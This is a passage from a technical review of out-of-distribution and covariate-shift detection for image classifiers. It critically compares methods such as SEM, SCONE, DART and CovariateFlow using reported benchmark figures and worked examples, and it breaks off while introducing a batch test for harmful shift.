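When the goal is to detect new classes, most of the scores tested so far wrongly rate the dog sketch as more unfamiliar than the wolf. The least demanding fix changes only the score, using the existing network and its training data. A more demanding one retrains the network on unlabelled inputs collected after deployment. A developer can also keep adjusting the detector while the system runs, provided that new-class inputs keep arriving along with familiar ones.

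### Subtracting style from the score

Yang and colleagues, who introduced full-spectrum detection, assume that an image's features combine meaning and style, and that the two vary independently. The probability of the features is then a product:

p(x) = p(meaning) × p(style).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives their score, SEM:

S(x) = log p(meaning) = log p(x) − log p(style).

The detector estimates log p(x) from features near the end of the network, which contain both meaning and style. It estimates log p(style) from the first-layer means and standard deviations, which separated MNIST digits from letters almost perfectly in the earlier test. Each estimate uses a Gaussian mixture, which models the training data as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The mixture for the late features has one Gaussian per class, and the mixture for style has three in total.

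The figures below are invented.

| Input | log p(x) | log p(style) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog photo | −8 | −3 | −5 |
| Dog sketch | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Wolf photo in an ordinary style | −14 | −3 | −11 |

A threshold of −8 on SEM accepts both dogs and refuses the wolf. No threshold on log p(x) alone can do that, because the dog sketch has the lowest value, so any threshold that refuses the wolf also refuses the sketch.

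The drawback of the subtraction is that it raises the score of anything in an unusual style, whatever it shows. Suppose a page of text has a log p(x) of −30 and a log p(style) of −25. Its SEM score is also −5, so the system accepts it as readily as an ordinary dog. SEM refuses the page only if its content makes log p(x) much lower than its style alone would.

### Likelihood ratios, the forerunner

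Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already used the same independence assumption to remove the influence of backgrounds. They wanted to identify bacteria from short DNA sequences, many of which come from bacteria that were undiscovered when the classifier was trained. They first trained a model to estimate the probability of a sequence. Its estimates depended heavily on the proportion of G and C in the sequence, so an unknown bacterium with a favourable proportion could score as familiar.

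Their solution was to train a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training sequences. They made the copies by replacing letters at random, usually 10–20% of them. This destroys many of the patterns that distinguish one bacterium from another, while the second model can still learn the general background. The score is the difference between the two models:

S(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x).

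Suppose a known bacterium scores −330 under the first model and −350 under the second, while an unknown one scores −320 and −325. The first model alone ranks the unknown one as more familiar. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 20 for the known bacterium and 5 for the unknown one, which correctly ranks the known one as more familiar.

On ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and 60 discovered after 2016, the ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. The best competing method reached 69.7%. The improvement was much larger on images. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to clothing, because digit images have more black background and the model gave black pixels high probabilities. The ratio raised AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the new classes, AUROC rose from 9.5%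 to 93.0%.

None of these tests included shifted familiar inputs. They show that a ratio can stop a common background from hiding a new class, but not that it can keep a detector from refusing a sketch of a dog. The derivation also assumes that each pixel or DNA letter belongs either to the background or to the meaning, but in a sketch the same pencil lines convey both the style and the shape of the dog. SEM's style numbers suit this case better because they summarize the whole picture.

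### Does SEM work?

SEM does very well on the case it was designed for. The next table shows its results on DIGITS, both in the old test, where only MNIST digits count as familiar, and in the test where the house numbers and postal digits also count.

| New classes | SEM AUROC, MNIST only | SEM AUROC, all digits | Softmax FPR95, MNIST only | SEM FPR95, MNIST only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 99.50 | 96.74 | 43.09 | 2.64 |
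| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 95.02 | 80.20 | 2.54 | 40.09 |
| Textures | 77.26 | 74.45 | 2.43 | 90.69 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.19 | 69.29 | 7.05 | 54.43 |

Adding the shifted digits lowered SEM's AUROC on the letters by less than three points, compared with 56 points for maximum softmax. For shifted digits alone against letters, the weighted-average formula gives an AUROC of about 96 for SEM and about 17 for softmax.

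The subtraction makes SEM worse than softmax at rejecting textures. On the old test, SEM accepted 91% of them at the usual threshold, while softmax accepted 2%. Textures look nothing like MNIST, so log p(style) is very low and subtracting it makes the SEM score high. Letters have the same style of background as MNIST digits, so the style term does little to raise their scores. Over the four far sets, SEM's FPR95 averages about 66%, against 6% for softmax. (The printed average for SEM is 53%, which does not match its four rows.) A developer who expects many plainly irrelevant inputs would need a second check, such as a limit on log p(style), though that would also refuse some sketches.

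SEM's lead on the OBJECTS photos was small. Its average AUROC on near new classes was 75.7, against 72.5 for the Mahalanobis score and 71.5 for softmax. Its FPR95 was worse than the energy score's, at 86.8% against 82.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that more complex pictures already lead a network to rely more on meaning, which leaves less style to remove. On the COVID X-rays, SEM averaged 97.2 AUROC on near new classes, 17 points ahead of the next method, but that benchmark includes no uninfected patients from other hospitals.

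Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of SEM separately on DIGITS. The figures are AUROCs with the shifted digits included.

| Score | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Style alone, log p(style) | 70.27 | 72.58 |
| Feature density alone, log p(x) | 87.28 | 60.80 |
| SEM | 88.47 | 69.73 |
| SEM before fine-tuning | 83.03 | 56.65 |

Feature density alone gets within 1.2 points of SEM on near new classes, so most of SEM's large lead there over the Mahalanobis score, which averaged 69.8, must come from something other than subtracting style. The subtraction helps more on far new classes, adding almost nine points, but the style score alone scores higher than SEM on them.

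The published method, shown in the last row, combines a new formula with ten extra rounds of training. These rounds make the style numbers of training pictures cluster more tightly and push away those of artificially blended pictures. Continuing the ordinary classification training alone raised the near result from 83.03 to 86.55, which is most of the benefit of fine-tuning. A developer who changes only the score should expect a result closer to the one without fine-tuning.

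### When meaning and style are not independent

If both densities were exact and the style numbers were part of x, the subtraction would give log p(meaning | style), the log probability of the meaning given the style. This equals log p(meaning) only when meaning and style are independent, and in real photo collections they often aren't.

Suppose the training set is half cats and half horses, with 95% of the cats photographed indoors and 95% of the horses outdoors. Only 5% of the outdoor photos then show cats, so a cat outdoors gets log 0.05, or −3.0. If animal and setting were independent, it would get log 0.5, or −0.7. The cat scores lower because most outdoor training photos show horses, even though both the animal and the setting are familiar.

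Subtraction can also remove evidence that the classifier needs. A system that separates ripe from unripe tomatoes depends on colour, and averages over first-layer channels contain a lot of colour information. Discounting those averages, or deleting the colour-sensitive directions from the network's features, could hide a new class that differs mainly in colour.

Even if meaning and style are independent, the two terms have to be on the same scale. SEM computes them from different layers, so a sketch may not lower both by the same amount. If a well-trained network already ignores most of the drawing style, the dog sketch might have a log p(x) of −9 and a log p(style) of −15, giving it an SEM score of +6, far above that of an ordinary dog photo. A wolf sketch with both terms at −15 would score 0, so the system would accept that too.

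The risk is greatest for styles absent from the training data. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so small errors in the fitted curve become large far from the centre. One possible safeguard is to multiply log p(style) by a weight chosen using altered pictures of trained classes and some held-out classes. A weight of zero gives plain feature density, which would have been nearly as good as SEM on the near classes in DIGITS.

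### Training on unlabelled deployment data

A deployed classifier receives many pictures that nobody has labelled, including examples of the changes in appearance it has to handle. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, use these pictures to train the classifier and the detector together. They model the incoming data as a mixture:

P(deployment) = (1 − a − b) P(ordinary familiar) + a P(shifted familiar) + b P(new classes).

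In most of their experiments, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1. Out of 100 incoming pictures, about 40 are ordinary, 50 are shifted and 10 show new classes, but the training procedure has no labels to tell it which are which. (The caption of the main results gives the two shares the other way round, but the figures match those from a test with the shares given here.)

SCONE extends an earlier method called WOODS, which assumes that the incoming data contain no shifted pictures. WOODS trains the network to score as many incoming pictures as possible below the threshold, while keeping nearly all the labelled training photos above it. Ordinary familiar pictures in the incoming data stay above the threshold because they resemble the labelled ones. Shifted pictures lack this resemblance, so training lowers their scores along with those of the new classes and makes the network less certain how to label the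 shifted pictures.

SCONE prevents this with a margin. It uses negative energy as the familiarity score S(x), with the threshold at zero during training, and solves this problem:

- minimize the share of deployment inputs with S(x) ≥ 0;
- let no more than 5% of labelled familiar inputs have S(x) ≤ m;
- keep the classification loss on labelled inputs below a fixed limit.

Setting the margin m to zero gives WOODS. With m = 10, nearly every labelled dog photo must score above 10. A noisy copy of one of those photos has similar features, and a network's output usually changes gradually between similar features, so the copy tends to score high too. Training lowers the scores of deployment inputs only as far as the margin requirement allows.

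Bai and colleagues prove a version of this argument for two classes. They assume that every shifted input lies within a distance δ of a familiar input from the same class, and that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the margin is greater than log 2 + Lδ/2, and every familiar input meets it and gets the right label, every shifted input also gets the right label. With L = 2 and δ = 3, the margin has to exceed about 3.7.

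Under the theorem, the detector also accepts every shifted input, but this result is trivial. The proof uses a simplified network with logits f/2 and −f/2, whose negative energy is always at least log 2. With the threshold at zero, this network would accept every input, including those from new classes. The proof supports the claim about classification, but evidence on detection has to come from experiments.

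The main experiments use CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise as the change in appearance. The new classes in this table are house numbers.

| Training | Accuracy on noisy photos | FPR95 on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the energy score | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, using deployment data | 37.6% | 0.8% |
| WOODS (no margin) | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE, margin 2 | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| SCONE, margin 10 | 84.7% | 10.9% |
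| SCONE, margin 20 | 84.6% | 19.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary photos is about 95% in every row. WOODS and Outlier Exposure almost eliminate misses, but their classifiers do much worse on noisy photos than a classifier with ordinary training. SCONE with a margin of 10 improves on ordinary training in both columns, and a larger margin only adds misses.

The advantage over ordinary training was smaller with other new classes. On scene photographs from Places, SCONE had an FPR95 of 37.6%, compared with 40.1% for energy with ordinary training. On cropped scenes from LSUN, energy with ordinary training did better, with an FPR95 of 8.3% compared with SCONE's 10.2%. With 100 ImageNet classes, Bai and colleagues compared SCONE only with WOODS. SCONE's margin raised accuracy on noisy photos from 44.5% to 65.3%, but it also raised FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%.

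The margin also helps less when shifted pictures are rare. When they made up 10% of the deployment data instead of 50%, the margin raised accuracy on noisy photos by less than five points compared with WOODS, while FPR95 went up by nine.

These results don't include how often the detector wrongly refuses noisy photos. Bai and colleagues set the test threshold to accept 95% of ordinary photos, and the FPR95 column gives the share of new-class photos that are also accepted. Their score plots show that noisy and ordinary photos overlap more under SCONE than under WOODS. But the margin raises the scores of ordinary photos too, which raises the 95% threshold. A noisy photo could therefore score well above zero and still be refused. Anyone using SCONE should count refusals of noisy photos separately.

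The test also gave SCONE an advantage over scores that use only the original training data, because SCONE's unlabeled deployment data contained the same type of noise and the same collection of new-class images as the test. This is reasonable if future inputs will resemble the deployment data. To find out what happens when they don't, a tester should reserve one kind of noise and one group of new classes for the test.

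### Making new classes that look like the training photos

A developer without deployment data can generate artificial outliers instead. The usual risk is that these look so different from the training photos that the network learns to detect their appearance. *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing what a training photo shows while keeping much of its background. The paper uses "nuisance" to mean the parts of an image that don't matter to its label.

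The SONA method partly covers a photo in random noise and uses an image generator to restore it. During restoration, it locates the regions most closely tied to the original label and steers them towards a different label, while preserving the regions least tied to the original label. In one example, a photo of a barn becomes a picture of an airliner in similar surroundings. The classifier then trains on these pictures as outliers, with an extra penalty if their features share too much information with those of the original photos.

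In tests with 200 ImageNet classes, SONA reached an average AUROC of 88.4 on new classes close to the known ones, compared with 83.3 for softmax and 84.8 for Outlier Exposure with real outlier photos. SONA scored 84.6 without the step that preserves the background. These results support the idea that outliers are most useful when they differ from the training data in meaning but not in appearance.

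The main comparison uses only ordinary photos of familiar classes, so it shows better detection of new objects like the wolf but doesn't test the sketch. Training with these outliers may help somewhat with the sketch, because relying on the background is less useful when the same background appears with both familiar and new objects. But the training images still don't include a dog drawn in pencil. Combining these outliers with altered pictures of the trained classes would address both the detection of new objects and the recognition of familiar ones whose appearance has changed.

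### Following familiar and new inputs as they drift

Retraining takes time, and conditions may change again before it finishes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the network as it is and updates only the detector. The method is designed for systems that work in one environment, such as a car. Fog affects known and unknown vehicles alike, so the features of both groups move. In their tests, the two groups remained roughly separable along a straight line in feature space, but the direction of that line depended on the change in appearance.

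Their method, DART, follows the line by tracking its two ends. One is a familiar prototype, the average features of inputs that the method currently takes to be familiar, and the other is a new-class prototype. If an input lies at distance d₁ from the familiar prototype and d₂ from the new-class one, its score is

S(x) = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂).

An input 2 units from the familiar prototype and 6 from the new-class one scores 0.75. The method needs no labels and no access to the training data. It works as follows:

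1. Compute the maximum softmax score of every input in the first batch. Split the batch into two groups at the threshold that maximizes the variance between them, and average each group's features to get the prototypes.
2. For each later batch, compute S(x) with the current prototypes and split the inputs again.
3. Discard inputs unusually far from their prototype, then average the features of the rest of each group.
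4. Move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.

Suppose each feature is a single number, with the familiar prototype at 0 and the new-class prototype at 10. Fog adds 4 to every feature, which moves the centres of the two groups to 4 and 14. A familiar input at 6 scores 0.4 with the old prototypes, so it looks more like a new class. If DART splits the next five batches correctly, the prototypes move to about 2.7 and 12.7, and the same input scores 0.67.

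DART keeps a familiar prototype and a new-class prototype for each of several layers and averages the scores across layers, because different changes to the inputs damage different layers. In one test, Gaussian noise mainly weakened the distinction between familiar and new-class inputs in late layers, while defocus blur did so in early ones. Every tenth batch, DART also compares the prototypes with the average features of inputs that have high softmax scores, to check whether the two have changed places. It swaps them if the familiar prototype is much further from that average than the new-class prototype and points in a less similar direction.

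Lee and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photos and five sets of new classes, applying each of 15 corruptions at high severity to all the images. DART's average FPR95 was 19.16%, a reported cut of 40.15 percentage points from the 59.31% of the next best method, ODIN, which uses a softmax score with rescaled logits and slightly altered inputs. On uncorrupted images, DART had an FPR95 of 15.95%, against 35.01% for the next best method.

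DART did much worse than its average on ImageNet-O, a set of natural images chosen to be difficult. It accepted 69% of those images, but fewer than 9% of new images showing scenes, plants and animals, or textures. Its advantage also depends on the metric. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, DART had a slightly better FPR95 than OODD, another method that adapts during use (52.7% versus 54.4%), but a worse AUROC (77.7% versus 83.6%).

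Lee and colleagues calculated FPR95 separately for each batch and averaged the results. In effect, each batch had its own threshold, chosen to accept 95% of its familiar inputs. A deployed system can't choose thresholds this way, because its inputs aren't labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. DART's reported FPR95 therefore measures how well it ranks inputs within a batch, and a system with one fixed threshold could miss more unfamiliar inputs.

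### When a batch contains few new-class inputs

Half of the inputs in the main tests came from new classes, which would be very unusual in most deployed systems. DART always divides a batch into two groups, even if nearly every input is familiar. When few inputs come from new classes, the lower group may consist mostly of familiar inputs that look strange. The new-class prototype then moves towards inputs like the dog sketch, and the detector learns to refuse them.

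Lee and colleagues measured this with ImageNet as the familiar data and photos of plants and animals as the new classes. They also tried a more cautious version that starts with five balanced batches and then moves each prototype only a twentieth of the way each time.

| New-class share of the batch | Standard AUROC | Standard FPR95 | Cautious AUROC | Cautious FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5 | 14.3% | not reported | not reported |
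| 20% | 93.9 | 23.0% | not reported | not reported |
| 10% | 70.3 | 68.6% | 96.2 | 14.0% |
| 5% | not reported | not reported | 95.3 | 17.0% |
| 1% | not reported | not reported | 89.2 | 30.2% |

The standard version gets much worse as the share of new-class inputs falls from 20% to 10%. The cautious version still works reasonably well at 1%, but only after starting with balanced batches. With batches of 200, five balanced batches contain 500 new-class inputs. These don't need labels, but someone has to supply them in roughly the right proportion. If they come from a different environment or show different new classes, the initial line may point the wrong way.

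Systems that receive one input at a time face a similar problem, because a single input can't form two groups. Lee and colleagues therefore started these tests with a small balanced set, then updated only the closer prototype after each input. On plants and animals, 20 starting inputs gave an AUROC of 93.7%, close to the 95.3% for full batches. On photos of places, even 200 starting inputs gave 76.1%, compared with 96.3% for full batches.

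The most serious failure happens when familiar inputs look much stranger than new ones. Lee and colleagues varied how severely they corrupted the familiar and new photos separately. When the new photos were lightly corrupted, AUROC was 99.5% with moderately corrupted familiar photos but fell to 0.29% with severely corrupted ones, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. They suspect that the severely corrupted familiar photos got lower softmax scores than the new-class photos. The check for swapped prototypes relies on the same scores, so it did not correct the mistake.

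They consider this reversal unlikely when both groups share an environment. That is reasonable for fog, but much less so for an app that receives both drawings and photographs, where a dog sketch and a clear photo of a wolf can easily arrive together. A developer could guard against the reversal by adding a few labelled pictures of trained classes, including heavily altered ones, to each batch. If those pictures began to score as new, the system could stop updating its prototypes and go back to an earlier pair.

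## Catching changes of appearance that make the model unreliable

A detector that ignores drawing style may also ignore a blurred lens, bad lighting or ink on a photograph of skin. These are all covariate shifts, so a rule that refuses only new classes should accept them. But some make a classifier give wrong answers. A developer who wants to refuse inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong, or inputs outside the conditions it was validated for, therefore needs a score that responds to such changes. Tests of these scores use altered images instead of images from new classes, so a high AUROC means the score separates altered images from ordinary ones.

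### Ink on photographs of skin

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tests how well 40 detection methods separate clean photographs of skin lesions from ones with ink marks or coloured reference charts. The researchers first trained networks to classify lesions as malignant or benign, using about 25,000 photographs without ink, rulers or charts.

They also sorted the marks by colour. The average lesion colour in their data was a reddish brown, with red, green and blue values of (176, 116, 77). A red chart was 81 units from that colour and a black one 124. They counted red, orange and yellow charts as similar to the lesion, and green, blue, black and grey charts as dissimilar. They counted only red ink as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

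Black ink was usually harder to detect than red ink, although it looks less like a lesion and so should have been easier. The study's title comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

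The table gives the AUROC of four scores on a ResNet-18 network.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.7 | 70.1 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| ViM | 75.3 | 74.5 | 65.2 | 64.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |

The study divides methods that work on an existing network into feature-based methods, such as the two distance scores, which use the network's internal features, and confidence-based methods, here including ViM, which use its output or the last layer before it. Averaged over ink and charts, AUROC was 7.1 points lower on dissimilar colours for the feature-based methods and 1.5 points lower for the confidence-based ones. A method with a small drop can still be a poor detector. Softmax loses little on the charts because it barely detects them in any colour.

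The missed marks also reduced the classifier's accuracy, which fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Across the ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly with how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink (r = 0.39). With four colours, the estimate is rough, but it does not support the hope that the most harmful marks will be the easiest to detect.

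### Changing the colour and changing the model

Photographs with red charts might have been easier to detect for an unrelated reason, such as the clinic that took them. To check, the researchers recoloured the charts but kept their texture, turning the similar charts black and giving the dissimilar ones the average lesion colour. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 95.4 to 96.1 on the charts given the lesion colour and fell from 96.7 to 93.8 on those turned black. All 30 methods that work on an existing network did better on the lesion-coloured charts than on the black ones.

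In an experiment with chest X-rays, researchers changed the model instead. They trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart, which appears bright in an X-ray, and then added squares of varying brightness to the test images, each covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score detected the brightest squares better than the darkest, by 6.3 points of AUROC. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. These networks' scores detected dark squares better than bright ones, by 4.3 points.

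Reversing the brightness of the heart reversed the ranking of the squares, which is the study's best evidence that the model's task affects what a detector catches. This dependence on the task also makes the effect hard to predict for a new system, so a developer would have to test artefacts on the actual model instead of ranking them by how strange they look to a person.

### How much depends on 22 photographs

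The difference between the two families of methods comes almost entirely from the ink. The figures below are the drops in AUROC, in percentage points, averaged over the published results for each kind of mark.

| Marks | Feature-based methods | Confidence-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Charts, original colours | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Charts, recoloured | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Only 22 photographs contain red ink and no other colour, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black, so the conclusion that feature-based methods are much more sensitive to colour depends heavily on those 22. The smaller effect on charts has much better support.

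The study reports a highly significant difference between red and green ink, but its test compares results across 25 trained networks. The difference would therefore probably persist if the network were retrained and tested on the same photographs. The test provides little evidence about whether another 22 photographs with red ink would give a similar result. The Mahalanobis score also had a higher AUROC on red ink with two other network designs, VGG16 and a vision transformer, but those results came from the same photographs.

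One of the supplementary measures exaggerates the effect. For the Mahalanobis score, the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.10% with red ink and 17.5% with other ink. The supplement describes this measure as unaffected by the number of images in each group. But if every accepted ink photograph counts as an error, a rule that accepts everything has an error rate of about 0.3% in the red-ink test and 27% in the other-ink test, only because the other-ink test contains many more ink photographs.

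The industrial results are weaker still. The researchers tested ink on pills and metal nuts, with 6 to 12 images of each colour. On the nuts, nearest neighbour's AUROC fell from 71.0 for black ink to 36.9 for blue. The researchers treat black as the colour closer to the metal, but by their own measurements blue is slightly closer, at a distance of 40.9 against 45.1, so the nuts can't count as evidence for the effect.

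All these figures also depend on choosing the detector well. The researchers tried 3,795 combinations of method and settings, and reported the best setting for each kind of artefact. For the Mahalanobis score, the main choice is which layer's features to use, and with some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. A developer has to choose a layer before knowing what colour the next ink mark will be, so the scores would probably be lower in practice.

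### Why a large change can get a small penalty

The proposed explanation is that the Mahalanobis score measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction, so a large change of colour adds little to the distance if skin photographs already vary a lot in colour.

Suppose one direction in feature space mainly represents colour and has a variance of 25, while another has a variance of 1. A black mark moves an image 10 units along the first direction, which adds 10²/25 = 4 to its squared distance. A red mark moves an image 3 units along the second, which adds 3²/1 = 9. The image with the black mark gets a higher familiarity score, even though its features changed more.

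To test this, the researchers found the main directions of variation in one layer's features and measured how well each direction separated similar-coloured artefacts from dissimilar ones. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47). This fits the ink results but can't fully explain them, because softmax does not divide by feature variance and its AUROC was still 6.5 points lower on the black charts than on the lesion-coloured ones.

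The researchers tried two remedies. The first, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images. The second, subspace projection, computes the score after removing the five directions that best separate similar from dissimilar colours. The researchers chose those directions using the charts and then tested the score on ink.

| Training or score | Mahalanobis, red ink | Mahalanobis, other ink | Softmax, red ink | Softmax, other ink |
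|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 | 63.6 | 69.8 | 68.7 |
| Light colour jitter | 85.6 | 70.9 | 63.5 | 71.8 |
| Heavy colour jitter | 87.3 | 75.2 | 58.4 | 71.7 |
| Projection | 77.5 | 75.8 | not applicable | not applicable |

The researchers conclude that jitter is unreliable because it narrows the gap between colours for some scores and widens it for others. Heavy jitter also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points. But for catching ink, how well the score detects each colour matters more than the gap. Light jitter looks useful with the Mahalanobis score, where it improved detection of both groups by at least seven points and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points. With softmax, light jitter made red ink harder to detect.

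Projection almost closed the gap for the Mahalanobis score and added only about two milliseconds per image. However, it is fragile: removing ten directions instead of five lowered the AUROC to 53.7 on red ink and 59.4 on other ink. With XOOD-M, another feature-based method, removing five directions lowered the AUROC on similar-coloured charts from 88.5 to 61.2. A developer also needs examples of artefacts in several colours to find the directions, and projection may not help with artefacts that vary in other ways, such as glare or hair.

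### Changing the camera instead of the detector

Most tests of image quality alter an existing digital photo, but a camera can also lose information while taking the picture. If a photo is so dark that a dog's outline disappears, brightening the file won't bring it back, but a longer exposure might have recorded it.

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the dataset ImageNet-ES (for "environment" and "sensor") to study changes of this kind. They captured 202,000 images with a real camera in a controlled setting, varying the lighting and camera settings such as shutter speed, aperture and ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies light). The images came from familiar ImageNet classes, so the correct labels stayed the same.

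They found that existing detectors did not handle these shifts. Training on images with varied lighting and camera settings, as well as the usual digital alterations, made classifiers more accurate on ImageNet-ES and on digitally corrupted photos. They also found that choosing better camera settings could improve accuracy substantially without a larger model.

This suggests that when a picture gets a low familiarity score, a system on a production line could also retake it with different camera settings before refusing it. That works only if the system controls the camera and the object is still there, so it can't help a hospital that receives finished scans from elsewhere. The system also needs some way to tell which settings suit the classifier, and if it relies on a score that misses purple ink on skin, it might choose bad settings.

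### Modelling the fine detail of an image

A detector can work without the classifier. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) train a separate model of what ordinary images look like. They argue that a detector based on a classifier inherits that classifier's peculiarities and needs the classifier to be good. Both are drawbacks when the goal is to find out whether a camera or scanner has developed a fault.

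The CovariateFlow method first blurs an image slightly. The blurred copy contains the coarse structure, and subtracting this copy from the original leaves the fine detail. A normalizing flow, a type of model that can calculate exact probability densities, then learns which fine detail normally accompanies a given coarse structure. Dust or electronic noise changes the detail even if the object is still recognizable.

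Probability alone is a poor score for this purpose. It detects added noise well, but the model rates blurred images and images with altered colours as highly probable. Viviers and colleagues therefore combine it with a second measurement, the length g of the gradient of the log probability. This shows how sharply the log probability would change if the pixels changed slightly. With the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar, the combined score is

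S(x) = −|log p(x) − μ₁| / σ₁ − |g(x) − μ₂| / σ₂,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two measurements on the training images, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. An image scores low if either measurement is unusually high or unusually low.

Suppose ordinary images have an average log probability of −100, with a standard deviation of 10, and an average gradient length of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A blurred photo with values of −80 and 35 scores −2 − 3 = −5. An ordinary photo with values of −95 and 52 scores −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9. Log probability alone would rank the blurred photo as more familiar than the ordinary one.

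The researchers trained the model only on clean images and tested it on many kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 58.3 | 25.5 |
| Gradient length | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| Both combined | 74.9 | 72.3 |

The combination is much better than either part alone, and it also beat the other generative models in the comparison. It is still weak on mild damage, scoring 65.9 on CIFAR-10 and 64.2 on ImageNet-200 at the lowest severity, compared with 81.7 and 80.0 at the highest.

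A high damage score also doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is likely to be wrong. CovariateFlow has no information about the classifier, so a developer can't use its score to determine whether a given amount of blur will change the classifier's answer. Scores rose with severity, but at different rates for different corruptions, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal damage. CovariateFlow also separated CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of house numbers, which belong to new classes, so a developer can't tell from an alarm alone whether the shift is covariate or semantic.

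### Small changes escape most detectors

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also tested changes much smaller than ink marks or heavy noise. One test used ImageNet-V2, the newer collection of ordinary photos, and another used GenImage, which has pictures of ImageNet classes made by image generators. Both were closer to the original ImageNet photos in the features of a vision transformer than artistic renditions or corrupted photos were.

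The table gives the AUROC for separating each set from ordinary ImageNet photos. The first four scores use a classifier trained without examples of the shift. The last method, DisCoPatch, learns from labelled examples of ordinary and altered images.

| Score | ImageNet-V2 | Generated pictures | Renditions | Corrupted photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
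| Nearest neighbour | 58.3 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| ViM | 57.9 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| DisCoPatch | 90.6 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 77.7 |

Most of the 14 scores that use an existing classifier had AUROCs between 54 and 59 on the two small shifts. Their FPR95 was usually above 91%, compared with 95% for guessing. Twelve anomaly detection methods did no better on ImageNet-V2, with AUROCs between 50 and 55, while three methods based on image generators reached 62 or 63.

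Missing these changes is not always a problem. ResNet-50 labelled most ImageNet-V2 photos correctly in Averly and Chao's tests, so a detector meant to stop failures should not refuse them all. Under the validated-conditions target, however, even a small change in how a scanner records images should lead to a refusal, and these scores would rarely detect it.

The network's features contain some of the missing information. Gabetni and colleagues compared layers of the transformer and found that the middle ones separated ordinary from altered images best. They suggest that the early layers mostly represent simple edges and textures, while the last ones mainly represent what matters for the label. This supports Li and colleagues' objection to looking for changes of appearance in a network's predictions.

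Gabetni and colleagues recover that information with a method called S-PUNA, which needs a pool of unlabelled images containing both ordinary and altered ones. It starts an "ordinary" group with the pool images closest to the known ordinary photos, and an "altered" group with the most distant ones. In each round, it adds more images to whichever group they are closer to. Before each round, it checks how widely the altered group's features spread over different directions, and it stops adding images when that spread begins to shrink. Gabetni and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary images have started to enter the altered group. The method then trains a small classifier on the two groups.

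With a pool in which half the images were altered, S-PUNA reached an average AUROC of 97.9 on the two small shifts. Over all four shifts, the average was 98.2, and it fell to 91.6 when only 5% of the pool was altered. These results are far better than those of the ordinary scores, but they depend on which images are in the pool. A detector trained on corrupted photos reached only 62.8 on ImageNet-V2 and 56.8 on generated pictures. The results also depend on how many examples the method starts with. On ImageNet-V2, starting with 50 in each group gave an AUROC of 96.4, but 100 gave 50.0, which is no better than guessing.

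### Testing a batch for harmful shift

A shift that is very hard to detect in one image can be easy to detect across a group. Suppose the familiarity scores of ordinary and altered photos follow equally wide bell curves, and the AUROC for single photos is 58%. The centres of the curves are about 0.29 standard deviations apart. The average score of 50 photos varies about one-seventh as much as a single score, so comparing averages of 50 would separate altered batches from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 92%.

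The calculation assumes that every photo in the batch has shifted and that the photos are independent. If only a tenth of them have shifted, the gap between the averages is a tenth as large, and detecting it equally well takes about 100 times as many photos. Fifty photos of the same patient also provide far less evidence than photos of 50 patients.

Averaging familiarity scores can show that a batch has changed, but not that the change is harmful. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test aimed at harm. It asks whether the training data still determine the answers on the new inputs. The method, called Detectron, works roughly as follows:

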